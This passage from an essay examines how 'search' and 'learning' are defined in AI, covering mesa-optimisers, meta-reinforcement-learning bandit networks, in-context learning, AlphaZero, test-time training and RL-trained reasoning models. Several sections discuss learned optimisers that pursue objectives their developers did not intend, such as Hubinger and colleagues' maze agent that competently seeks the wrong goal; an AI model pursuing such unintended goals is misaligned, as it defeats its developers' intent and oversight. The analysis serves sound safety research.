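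Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser whose objective is, roughly, reproductive success, but they warn that the analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny. Their definition of an optimiser, read strictly, excludes evolution because nothing in nature explicitly represents that objective.

Gradient descent meets every test for search, though people disagree about why. Vendrov stresses the number of candidates it goes through, often millions. Wentworth replies that it does almost none of its work by checking consequences, because it calculates which direction will reduce the error and moves that way. Vendrov would not call five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters very search-like. He argues that in so short a run, most of the result comes from whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal.

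The chess network makes each move in one pass, with no tree search around it. The AXRP podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) discusses whether such a network looks ahead internally, which cannot be determined just by watching its moves. It is also unclear what counts as evaluating a candidate. If the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gives to moves count as evaluations, a single pass is already narrow search. The Sokoban definition avoids this result by requiring predicted outcomes, so the network would have to represent where each move leads. Rubi Hudson's post *searching for searching for search* (2024) concludes that looking for search inside networks is so "conceptually fraught" that it may not be worth pursuing.

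The definitions disagree most about the line-by-line proof. Newell and Simon would call it search, just as they counted solving an equation as search when each step offered only one option. The three definitions that require alternatives exclude it. Wentworth's definition would include it if the same intuition could prove many kinds of theorem.

### The dilemma

These disagreements lead to an objection to the claim about cognition. If "search" means narrow search, the claim leaves out much competent behaviour. If it means wide search, the claim covers that behaviour only because almost everything counts as search, so calling a system a searcher is no longer informative.

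The behaviour that a narrow definition of search excludes is often impressive. Demski mentions plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, and guided missiles, whose planning probably uses fixed formulas. Vendrov thinks AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Even a small network that does no explicit search can learn to head for the nearest key in a simple game of keys and chests. People may not meet the definition of an optimiser either, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes a function they try to maximise. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless count human brains as mesa-optimisers.

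Assigning these cases to learning would not fully defend the claim. Training explains how AlphaStar acquired its policy, but the claim about cognition also has to cover what AlphaStar does during a game, when nothing lasting changes. The defense also doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has never learned anything.

A wider definition has problems too. One reader complained that Wentworth's version would include every way of solving a problem, even lookup tables, which store an answer for every question. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This excludes most lookup tables but not Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of the equations until each unknown stands alone. The method never evaluates a possible solution. Vendrov finds it "quite strange" to call this search. Wentworth's restriction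 may also exclude too much. A program that can only search chess positions handles a narrow class of problems, yet chess was Sutton's clearest example of the power of search.

People have a good reason to stretch the word "search". CompCogNeuro, a teaching resource in computational neuroscience, considers a problem with 100 yes-or-no dimensions, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Dividing them among 100 billion neurons would still leave about 10¹⁹ for each one. A brain therefore can't check combinations one by one and has to work on the dimensions directly. CompCogNeuro still calls this search, although the method is useful because it avoids the one-by-one checking that defines search in the narrow sense.

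In a forum discussion with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, another participant was confused by how people talked about search and joked about having become a "search panpsychist". This name for the wide view refers to panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has a mind. The participant worried that the usual conception of search was too narrow, and found it hard to imagine how a network could quickly and reliably find the exits of mazes without doing something that deserved to be called search.

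A definition from behavioural biology suits the maze case. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues list the essentials of search as a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, adaptive changes of position and often a rule for when to stop. A network that moves around a maze until it finds the exit can meet all these conditions. But it might do so by control alone, reacting to each corridor as it comes, so finding the exit does not show that it compares plans internally.

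Shah replied to the joke that, on the panpsychist view, any trained policy with general intelligence is a mesa-optimiser by definition. The chance that training produces a mesa-optimiser is then the chance that it produces general intelligence, and no experiment on the inside of a network could change that estimate. The claim about cognition has the same problem. If every successful thought counts as search, the claim predicts nothing about how people think, so no psychological finding could refute it.

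McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers' habit of naming parts of their programs after mental abilities, which makes such claims look better supported than they are. He argued that researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assume what they ought to demonstrate. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies the warning to later AI, arguing that such language misleads the public and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems.

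GPS was one of McDermott's examples. He complained that its name had caused needless excitement and, according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. In 1976, then, "searcher" was the modest term, a plain description of a program that moves through a network of states. It also describes AlphaGo Zero's tree search. An engineer could rename that procedure G0034 and still show that it generates continuations, evaluates them and counts visits. Without the word "search", someone who claims that AlphaStar searches could point only to how well it plays.

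### Whether the degree of search predicts anything

A vague term can still mark a useful scale. No exact angle makes a hill steep, but a cyclist can use the gradient to predict how hard the climb will be. Vendrov's scale would be useful in the same way if the number of candidates a system evaluates helped predict its behavior.

The number of candidates a process examines does not predict which of two different systems is stronger. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which examined far more positions per second. The number also does not measure how much a process achieves. Demski discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure this by how small a target the process hits within a space of possibilities. A program that draws 1,000 random candidates and keeps the best will typically land in about the top thousandth of the space, which is equivalent to halving the space about ten times. Someone who writes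 a correct proof line by line may hit a far smaller target with only one candidate.

A better searcher can even rank lower on the scale, because it needs fewer tries. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action, and so would be the same as optimal control. The scale therefore works best within a single system whose generator and scoring method stay fixed. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* similarly recommends that reports on prompt optimisers state which prompts are allowed, how the program alters them, what objective it uses and how many evaluations it can run. With those details, a reader can interpret a difference in the number of candidates tried.

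Within such limits, the degree of search helps predict gains from computation, as it did for Jones's Hex players. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a comparison of two kinds of model on mazes. Some models wrote out only the solution, while others had learned from records of A* searches and wrote out a search before answering. On small mazes, the direct models did about as well as the smaller search models, but the gap widened as the mazes grew. This fits the degree view, though the search models had also trained on richer examples, so the number of candidates may not explain the whole difference. Another experiment in the paper supports the view more directly, since a model's performance improved consistently as its search budget at test time increased.

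A search process should improve with more computation, but so should many other processes, so improvement alone does not show that a system is searching. The Sokoban network also plays better when it gets extra thinking steps at the start of a puzzle, and earlier researchers concluded from this that it plans internally. But a program that calculates π by adding up a series also gets closer with every term, without comparing any candidates.

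The evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar problems. Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, though he presents this as an intuition. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. They imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it will reliably go to the wrong places, and if it plans its routes, it will be good at reaching them.

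The network that heads for the nearest key shows that a system can make this kind of mistake without searching. Vendrov also suspects that AlphaZero's policy network, used alone, might share the failures of search, because it learned to imitate a search's results. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. A fair test of Vendrov's suspicion would need two systems that perform equally well on familiar problems and differ only in how many candidates they compare.

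## What counts as learning

The word "learning" is about as ambiguous as "search". AlphaGo Zero clearly learned during its three days of self-play, when training adjusted its parameters. The disputed cases are systems whose parameters no longer change but whose behaviour still improves as they gather information.

### Four senses of the word

Neural network engineers usually use "learning" to mean parameter updates. In this sense, a network learns while training adjusts its parameters and stops learning when its makers freeze them. Anyone with access to the parameters can check whether the network has learned by comparing their values before and after.

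In-context learning is improvement within one episode or prompt while the parameters stay fixed. A language model learns in this sense when it correctly uses three invented words whose meanings a user has just given it. The gain disappears when the session ends.

Older definitions do not mention parameters. Herbert Simon's 1983 essay *Why Should Machines Learn?* defines learning as any adaptive change in a system that lets it do the same task, or others of the same kind, better the next time. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* defines a program as learning from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. Unlike Simon's definition, Mitchell's does not require the change to carry over to the next attempt, so it also admits an improvement that vanishes an hour later. Readers usually take both to mean a lasting improvement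 caused by experience, wherever the system stores it.

People also say that someone "learned" a fact, such as that a meeting has moved to three o'clock. A calendar program that records the new time will answer one question better from then on. Few people would say the calendar had learned anything, although they would say its owner had.

### One gambler, two descriptions

A problem called the two-armed bandit shows how these senses come apart. A gambler has two slot machines, A and B. Each pays one coin with a fixed probability that the gambler does not know, and at the start every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After s wins and f losses on a machine, the gambler's estimate of its probability is

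(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

With no pulls, this gives ½. Suppose A has paid three times in four pulls and B has paid nothing in one. The estimate is 4/6, or 2/3, for A and 1/3 for B.

A is the obvious choice if only one pull remains. With many pulls left, B may be worth another try, because a single loss is weak evidence. The chance that B is the better machine is still one in seven, and three wins in a row would raise its estimate to match A's. A good gambler must therefore balance collecting coins now against finding out which machine pays more.

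One can describe this gambler as a learner who keeps four running totals (wins and losses on each machine), updates one of them after every pull, and makes better choices as the estimates improve. One can also describe the same behaviour as a fixed policy that takes the history as input. The policy is a table that never changes, with a row for every possible sequence of pulls and results, and each row lists the machine to pull next. Before each pull, the gambler finds the row that matches the record so far and pulls the machine listed there.

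Both descriptions predict the same choice in every situation, so no record of the gambler's choices could show which is right. But the table is much larger. Each pull has four possible outcomes, so the table needs 1,024 rows for the sixth pull and about 1.1 trillion for the twenty-first. The running totals have only 56 possible combinations after five pulls and 1,771 after twenty. A physical system that plays well for long is unlikely to contain the full table, so there is reason to expect it to contain something like the totals.

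### A network that improves with frozen parameters

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent neural network on this problem. A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity forward from one step to the next, which gives it a temporary memory. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's parameters so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, each with 100 pulls on two new machines whose probabilities were drawn at random. Before every pull, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull.

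Wang and colleagues then froze the parameters and tested the network on 300 new episodes, clearing its memory before each one. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better machine. If A pays 70% of the time and B 40%, every pull of B adds 0.3 to the regret.

The frozen network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for bandit problems. Thompson sampling pulls each machine with the probability that it is the best, so it would choose B one time in seven in the example above. UCB adds a bonus to the estimate of any machine it has seldom tried, much as AlphaGo Zero's search does with moves. The network did worse than the Gittins index calculation, which gives the optimal strategy for this setting. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, the network performed at chance level, which confirms that it relied on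 the results of its own pulls.

These scores somewhat overstate the network's performance, because they average the five best of 100 randomly chosen training settings. However, Wang and colleagues chose the five using one half of the test episodes and reported their performance on the other half, and the comparison with chance does not depend on the selection.

In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn. In one example, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network, and the activity of the trained network then carries out a second, separate learning procedure. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the two procedures the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop changes the network's parameters, while the inner loop runs in the network's activity and can continue when the parameters are frozen.

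The inner procedure need not resemble the outer one, and it can exploit regularities in the problems on which the network trained. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the machines so that their probabilities always added up to one. A loss on B is then as informative as a win on A. The record in the example would amount to four wins in five for A, and the estimate would rise from 2/3 to 5/7. UCB and Thompson sampling in their standard forms do not use this information, because their designers did not have linked machines in mind. But because the learned procedure is specialised, it will probably work only on problems in or near the range the network trained on.

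### The argument over what emerged

The 2020 forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* presented this research, which Botvinick co-authored with Wang and others, as evidence that learning algorithms arise spontaneously inside trained networks. Some readers thought this was important for AI safety, because if training can produce a learner nobody designed, that learner might pursue something the network's developers did not intend.

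Rohin Shah replied under the post that the result was "extremely basic RL theory" (reinforcement learning). An agent that cannot see which machine is better has to use its past observations, so any good policy for the problem depends on history. Training finds good policies, so it found one that depends on history. He compared it with a program that plays the video game Pong and uses the ball's position to decide where to move its paddle, which nobody would announce as the emergence of a learning algorithm.

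The two sides disagreed less about the network than this exchange suggests. Shah accepted that one could reasonably describe it either as conditioning on observations or as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm, and he wrote that a policy in such a problem "needs to learn". He objected to the surprise at a result that theory predicts, and to other readers' readiness to change their minds about AI risk because of it. The post's author answered that the researchers knew the theory and had still considered the finding notable.

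Shah argues convincingly that the network's good performance was to be expected and does not reveal how the network achieves it. The Pong comparison is weaker. A program that has mastered Pong also responds to what it observes, but it returns the ball about as well in its first minute as in its tenth, whereas Wang's network improves within each episode, from guessing at the start to choosing much better by the end.

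Another participant used weather forecasting to show how gradual the transition can be. Where rain always lasts two days, a system that predicts the weather needs to know only that rule. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, the system's forecasts improve as it sees more rainy days in a row. If the pattern itself keeps changing, a good forecaster has to work out from recent days which pattern applies. Such a forecaster closely resembles a general learning algorithm, although no step added a separate learner.

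Mikulik, in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, called the word "learning" overloaded and proposed using more concrete language instead. He was discussing the question with Evan Hubinger, his co-author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, who had argued that training can adjust a network only after it has acted, so if acting well in an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. Mikulik objected that an engineer could update the parameters after every single observation. To him, learning suggested a lasting change, and training could instead have made any change that lasted into the next step. He thought a better explanation was that parameter updates are a clumsy way to track what has happened in an episode, since a network can add one to a running total in its memory much more directly.

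### Looking for the running totals

Later work tested a point that Shah had said performance alone could not establish. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained recurrent networks with ideal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. They chose tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

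They wrote both the network and the ideal agent in the same form:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) and sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here x is what the agent has just experienced, s is its memory and y is its output. In the bandit problem, the ideal agent's memory is the four totals. If A pays, g adds one to A's wins, and f then picks the next machine. With the parameters fixed, f and g never change, but s changes at every step. Mikulik and colleagues note that one can see such a system as "an adaptive policy or an online learning algorithm", so both descriptions from the 2020 argument are correct.

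The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal agents. In an illustration, networks trained on 20-step episodes kept performing well for 30 steps. This is evidence against a memorised table, which would have no rows for the longer histories.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the memories by training one network to translate the ideal agent's totals into the recurrent network's internal state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The translated states mostly led to the same outputs, so the recurrent network seems to keep something equivalent to the totals and to use it in roughly the same way.

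The translation of states is weak evidence by itself, since it often worked about as well for untrained networks. This is probably because even random connections preserve a trace of recent inputs, from which a translator can recover the totals. The match in outputs is stronger evidence, but the tasks were very small. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that training approximates the ideal strategy only if the network is capable enough to represent it and the training procedure finds the best possible parameters, and neither is guaranteed on harder problems.

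### Language models and their prompts

Most language models are transformers, which have no recurrent memory and process the whole preceding text each time they produce a word. The phrase "a fixed policy that reads its history" describes a transformer almost literally. A transformer can still do what Wang's network does, because it can recompute from the full text whatever a memory could hold.

When Mikulik asked for a task that requires learning within a single step, Hubinger suggested predicting what a person will write next, since the model has to learn from the prompt what that person is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, especially if someone gives a model new mathematical definitions and it uses them to produce original proofs. He added that this kind of learning need not involve a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model.

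Other cases look like learning but may not be. Suppose a prompt contains three solved additions and then a fourth without its answer. Sceptics argued in 2020 that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had learned whatever arithmetic it knew in training rather than from such examples, which only indicated that the task was arithmetic. Mikulik's example with new definitions is a better test, because those definitions cannot have been in the model's training data.

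One proposal for how transformers learn in context is that they carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues made this case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number goes with 3. A simple model predicts y = w·x, starting from w = 0, and gradient descent improves w with the rule

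w ← w + 0.1 × Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and the third step gives a prediction of 5.25. The predictions approach the right answer, 6.

One can also write the first prediction as 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3. This is a sum of the earlier answers, 2 and 4, each multiplied by a number obtained by comparing its x with the new x. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, likewise compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up their contents with weights based on the comparison. A layer of attention can therefore have the same effect as one step of gradient descent, and several layers can have the same effect as several steps. The value of w exists only in the network's temporary activity, and the network's parameters do not change.

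Von Oswald and colleagues showed this for simplified attention layers and small regression problems. Their result does not show that large language models work the same way. Mikulik gave a different account, based on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find earlier text resembling the current text and use what followed it. If that research is right, he wrote, in-context learning runs on a fairly simple mechanism, similar to answering a question by finding the most similar past cases. The two accounts are close when gradient descent takes only one step, because its prediction is then also a weighted sum of past answers.

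### Sutton on continual learning

Richard Sutton has since said that "all learning is continual. It's not a special phase." He was speaking on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab. Sutton thinks people and animals always act and learn at the same time, and that the phrase "continual learning" became necessary only because the field had come to treat learning as something that happens before use.

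The argument for this is what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it. No approximation stays good enough everywhere, so the agent has to keep revising. A well-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew when it trains on new material. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method called continual backprop.

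If Sutton is right, a language model with frozen parameters has stopped learning, however much knowledge it contains. The same is true of AlphaGo Zero after training, so "search plus knowledge" describes the finished program better than "search plus learning". Anyone making the claim about design then has to specify whether the finished system must itself learn or whether learning is needed only to produce it.

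Sutton's sentence is too strict as a definition, because it fits poorly with his own examples in *The Bitter Lesson*. Engineers typically trained speech and vision networks and then used them unchanged. His position is more plausible as a claim about what an intelligent agent needs in a changing world, but it does not settle where the changes have to happen. In-context learning lets a frozen model revise its approximations for the length of a session. An AI agent that writes down what worked and reads its notes the next day can improve for much longer. Its parameters stay the same, but if the notes count as part of the agent, the agent has changed in a way that Simon's definition covers.

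### Which senses are informative

Storing a fact is too weak a criterion for learning in a theory of intelligence, because every hard disk meets it. "Any response to observation" is also too weak and, like the widest sense of "search", would include too much. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare mentions, alongside test-time training, that a robot changes its behaviour in response to new data whenever it adjusts to the forces on its joints. If that were enough for learning, a thermostat would also learn when it responded to a change in temperature.

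Defining learning as parameter updates or as lasting improvement excludes such cases, and it is easy to test whether a system meets either definition. To test for lasting improvement, an experimenter clears the system's temporary memory, gives it new problems and compares the results with earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero passed such a test throughout its training. Wang's network, once frozen, would fail it because it starts every test episode in the same state. Under either definition, "search plus learning" is an informative description of how engineers built AlphaGo Zero.

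Wang's network improves within an episode, but the improvement does not last beyond it, and there is no evidence that the network compares candidates before it acts. The improvement is therefore neither lasting learning nor narrow search. Anyone who holds that all thinking is search or learning needs to count in-context learning as learning too. The claim can still have content if in-context learning requires measured improvement over the episode, which excludes the thermostat and the Pong program.

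If changes in a network's memory count as learning, the learning part is much harder to isolate than it is in AlphaGo Zero. In the networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied, the same parameters determine how the memory changes and which action follows, and both happen at every step. Further training to make such a network learn faster within an episode would probably also change how it chooses actions.

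## How search and learning turn into each other

Search and learning overlap even when each is strictly defined. A process is search in the narrow sense if it works by comparing candidates, and it is learning if it results in a lasting improvement, so a single process can be both. If many processes are both, search and learning are not two kinds of process, and the claims about design and cognition need some other way to distinguish them.

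### Learning as search

Tom Mitchell's 1982 paper *Generalization as Search* treats learning a concept from examples as a search through its possible definitions. Suppose a program has to work out which objects belong to a category, and every object is large or small, red or blue, and a circle or a triangle. A definition specifies each feature or leaves it open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible definitions. If a small red circle belongs, only the eight definitions that include it remain. If a large red circle belongs too, size doesn't matter, and four remain. If a small blue circle does not belong, only "red circle" and "anything red" remain. If a red triangle does not belong either, the definition must be "red circle".

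Mitchell's method keeps only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that still fit the examples. All the others that fit lie between them, so the method doesn't have to list every one. The procedure is a search. Its result is a definition that the program can use from then on, so the program has also learned.

Training a neural network is similar, with parameter settings in place of definitions. Gradient descent counts as search by most of the definitions of search considered earlier. But some learning compares no candidates. The gambler who adds one to a running total after each win improves later choices without trying other totals. So "all learning is search" is true only in the wide sense of "search".

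### Planning as learning

The overlap also runs in the other direction, since planning can consist of learning from imagined experience. Sutton's Dyna, an agent design from 1990, works this way. After each action, the agent adjusts its estimate of how good that action was:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here, taking action a in situation s led to situation s′ and reward r. The maximum is the value of the best action available in s′, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α determines how far the estimate moves. The agent also records the step in a world model. Between real actions, it picks steps from the model and applies the same formula to them, as if they had just happened.

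Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C to an exit that gives a reward of 1, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. After the first walk, only the step from C has a value, 1. An agent without a model needs a second walk to give the step from B a value of 0.9, and a third to give the step from A a value of 0.81. A Dyna agent can replay the steps from B and A in its model and have all three values after one walk. In a maze experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent took about 25 attempts to find a nearly optimal route without imagined steps, and about three with 50 imagined steps after every real one.

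The imagined steps count as planning because the agent uses them to work out the consequences of actions it is not taking at that moment. They also count as learning because they make lasting changes to the same table of values that real experience changes.

AlphaZero's tree search looks like a harder case for this argument, since it leaves the network's parameters alone. However, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it approximates a standard step in reinforcement learning. Such a step looks for new move probabilities that favour valuable moves without departing too far from the old ones. For AlphaZero, the step is to choose the probabilities y that maximise

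Σ q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(π, y)

where π is the network's original policy, q(a) is the average value that the search has found for move a, and KL measures how far y is from π. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes, so the network's first opinion counts for less as the search goes on.

Suppose the network gives move A 20% and move B 80%, but A's average value in the search is 0.3 higher than B's. If the constant c in AlphaZero's search formula is 1, λ is about 0.25 after 12 passes, and the best y gives each move 50%. After 150 passes, λ is about 0.08, and A gets 80%. The visit counts approximately follow these probabilities. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that used the exact solution in place of the visit counts. It outperformed the original, especially when the search was short, which suggests that the match matters in practice.

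### Amortisation and its break-even point

AlphaZero's training copies the results of search into the network. This is a form of amortisation, which means training a system to immediately give the answers that search would otherwise work out each time. Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts it with direct optimisation, which computes the best response afresh for every problem, as a tree search does. An amortised optimiser instead learns a mapping from problems to solutions and applies it to new problems. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each use of it takes little.

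Amortisation saves computation only if there are enough problems to solve. Suppose search uses 1,000 units of computation per problem, training uses 1,000,000 units once, and the trained system uses 1 unit per answer. For N problems, search uses 1,000N units, while training and answering together use 1,000,000 + N. The two totals are equal when N = 1,000,000 / 999, or about 1,001 problems, and beyond that the trained system uses less computation.

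This calculation assumes that the trained answers are as good as the searched ones. Suppose only nine in ten are right, checking adds no computation, and the system falls back on search for the rest. The average answer then takes 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 units, and the break-even point rises to about 1,112 problems. If only half are right, it is about 2,004. If nobody can check the answers, the comparison is no longer valid, because errors in the trained answers go uncorrected.

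Millidge says the main difficulty is getting a set of solutions to learn from. In the example, search could produce only 1,000 of them with the whole training budget. He also argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one only models its examples as well as possible. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas a network that learns chess by amortisation needs millions of games.

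In AlphaZero, the training examples improve because the search keeps finding better moves than the current network would choose. Extra computation can therefore raise the limit that the examples impose on what the network learns. If the examples stayed the same, that limit would make learning different in kind from search.

### Training for a single problem

Researchers sometimes train a system for a single problem, a method called test-time training, even though the break-even calculation implies that this should be a waste. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 system for classifying images. Before classifying a corrupted image, the system trained on it by predicting how far it had been rotated. This training improved the system's accuracy, although it never compared different answers.

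*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why training a model on the problem it is trying to solve can help. A model that stays fixed after training has to be ready for every problem it might meet, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. If it instead trains after the problem arrives, it can use all its capacity on that problem.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, trains on variants of a problem it cannot yet solve. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the silver-medal standard. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

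Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that a language model first generates easier versions of the target problem, and AlphaProof then does reinforcement learning on them. Jason Rute (2024), on a forum for Lean users, passed on examples from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. If a statement is about all numbers, the system might first try to prove it for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Each proof that passes the check changes the parameters, so AlphaProof learns from the variants. But the variants exist only because of the target, and all of this is work on one Olympiad problem.

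Yuksekgonul and colleagues go further and train the model on the target problem itself. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts with an open language model and a problem whose solutions can be scored numerically, such as by the speed of a program. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 solutions, a computer scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters. The method also stores earlier solutions and gives the model promising ones to improve. It chooses them with a formula much like the one in AlphaGo Zero's search, but scores each earlier solution by the best result reached from it so far instead of the average.

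The training also favours exceptional results over good averages. Suppose one approach always scores 0.6, while another scores 1 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the first, because its average is 0.6 rather than 0.1. TTT-Discover instead uses the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β determines how much weight the top scores get. With β = 10, the first approach gets 6 and the second about 7.7. The second is better for discovery, because the method has to produce only one excellent solution.

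TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955 from 0.380924 to 0.380876. With its parameters frozen, the same language model reached 0.380906 in the same number of attempts, also better than the earlier record, so training accounted for only part of the improvement. On a second inequality, TTT-Discover fell just short of the record.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the contributions of training and reuse on a programming task where the goal was to make a particular matrix calculation run as fast as possible. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

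| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Parameters trained during the task | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training saved 858 microseconds when attempts built on earlier solutions, but only 78 when every attempt started from scratch. The two parts are easy to identify and switch on or off, but the effect of one depends heavily on the other, so the system does poorly on the test of separate change. The evidence comes from one task, and the researchers say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

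A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), makes the learning part smaller and easier to isolate. It trains only a compact model that suggests high-level changes, which takes less computation than adapting the much larger model that writes the solutions. But the small model still learns during the search, from the scores of the solutions it has helped to produce.

TTT-Discover costs about $500 per problem, which is consistent with the break-even calculation. A hard problem can take thousands of attempts, and training in the early rounds improves the later ones. The cost is therefore spread over 25,600 attempts at one problem instead of over many problems.

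### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. Asked to factor 8,051, such a model might try 7, 11 and 13, find that none of them divides it, and go back and try another method. It might then rewrite 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97. No separate search program runs this trial and backtracking. The trained network generates the candidates, evaluates them and determines when to abandon an approach, all in the text it writes.

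Much of the training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The model makes several attempts at a mathematical or programming problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds ability or only helps the model reach more quickly solutions it could already find through repeated sampling.

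Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

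Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the success rate within 256 attempts fell. Base models also sometimes produced long, reflective solutions to very hard problems, so training did not introduce that style of reasoning.

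If these results hold generally, the training is a clear case of amortisation. The model can do in one attempt what previously took many, but it loses some solutions that the base model found only rarely. In the case that Yue and colleagues tested, distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, instead increased the share of problems the model could solve, however many attempts it was allowed.

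*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues in reply that pass@k gives base models too much credit. When another model checked the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found that base models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while trained models scored well even when several checks all had to approve. This is a fair criticism of the mathematical results, but it doesn't refute them. Yue and colleagues had inspected solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard problems that the base model solved. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

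The results also vary with the size of the model and the kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that, on a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. On a logic puzzle that was probably rarer in the original training data, training let models of both sizes solve more. Size matters because the leading models of 2026 are probably much larger than any in these comparisons.

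The clearest evidence of new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old computer game into programming problems in a syntax they invented, so no model could have seen solutions before. On one family of these problems, a base model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because every attempt scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce. They therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved all the new test problems in that family.

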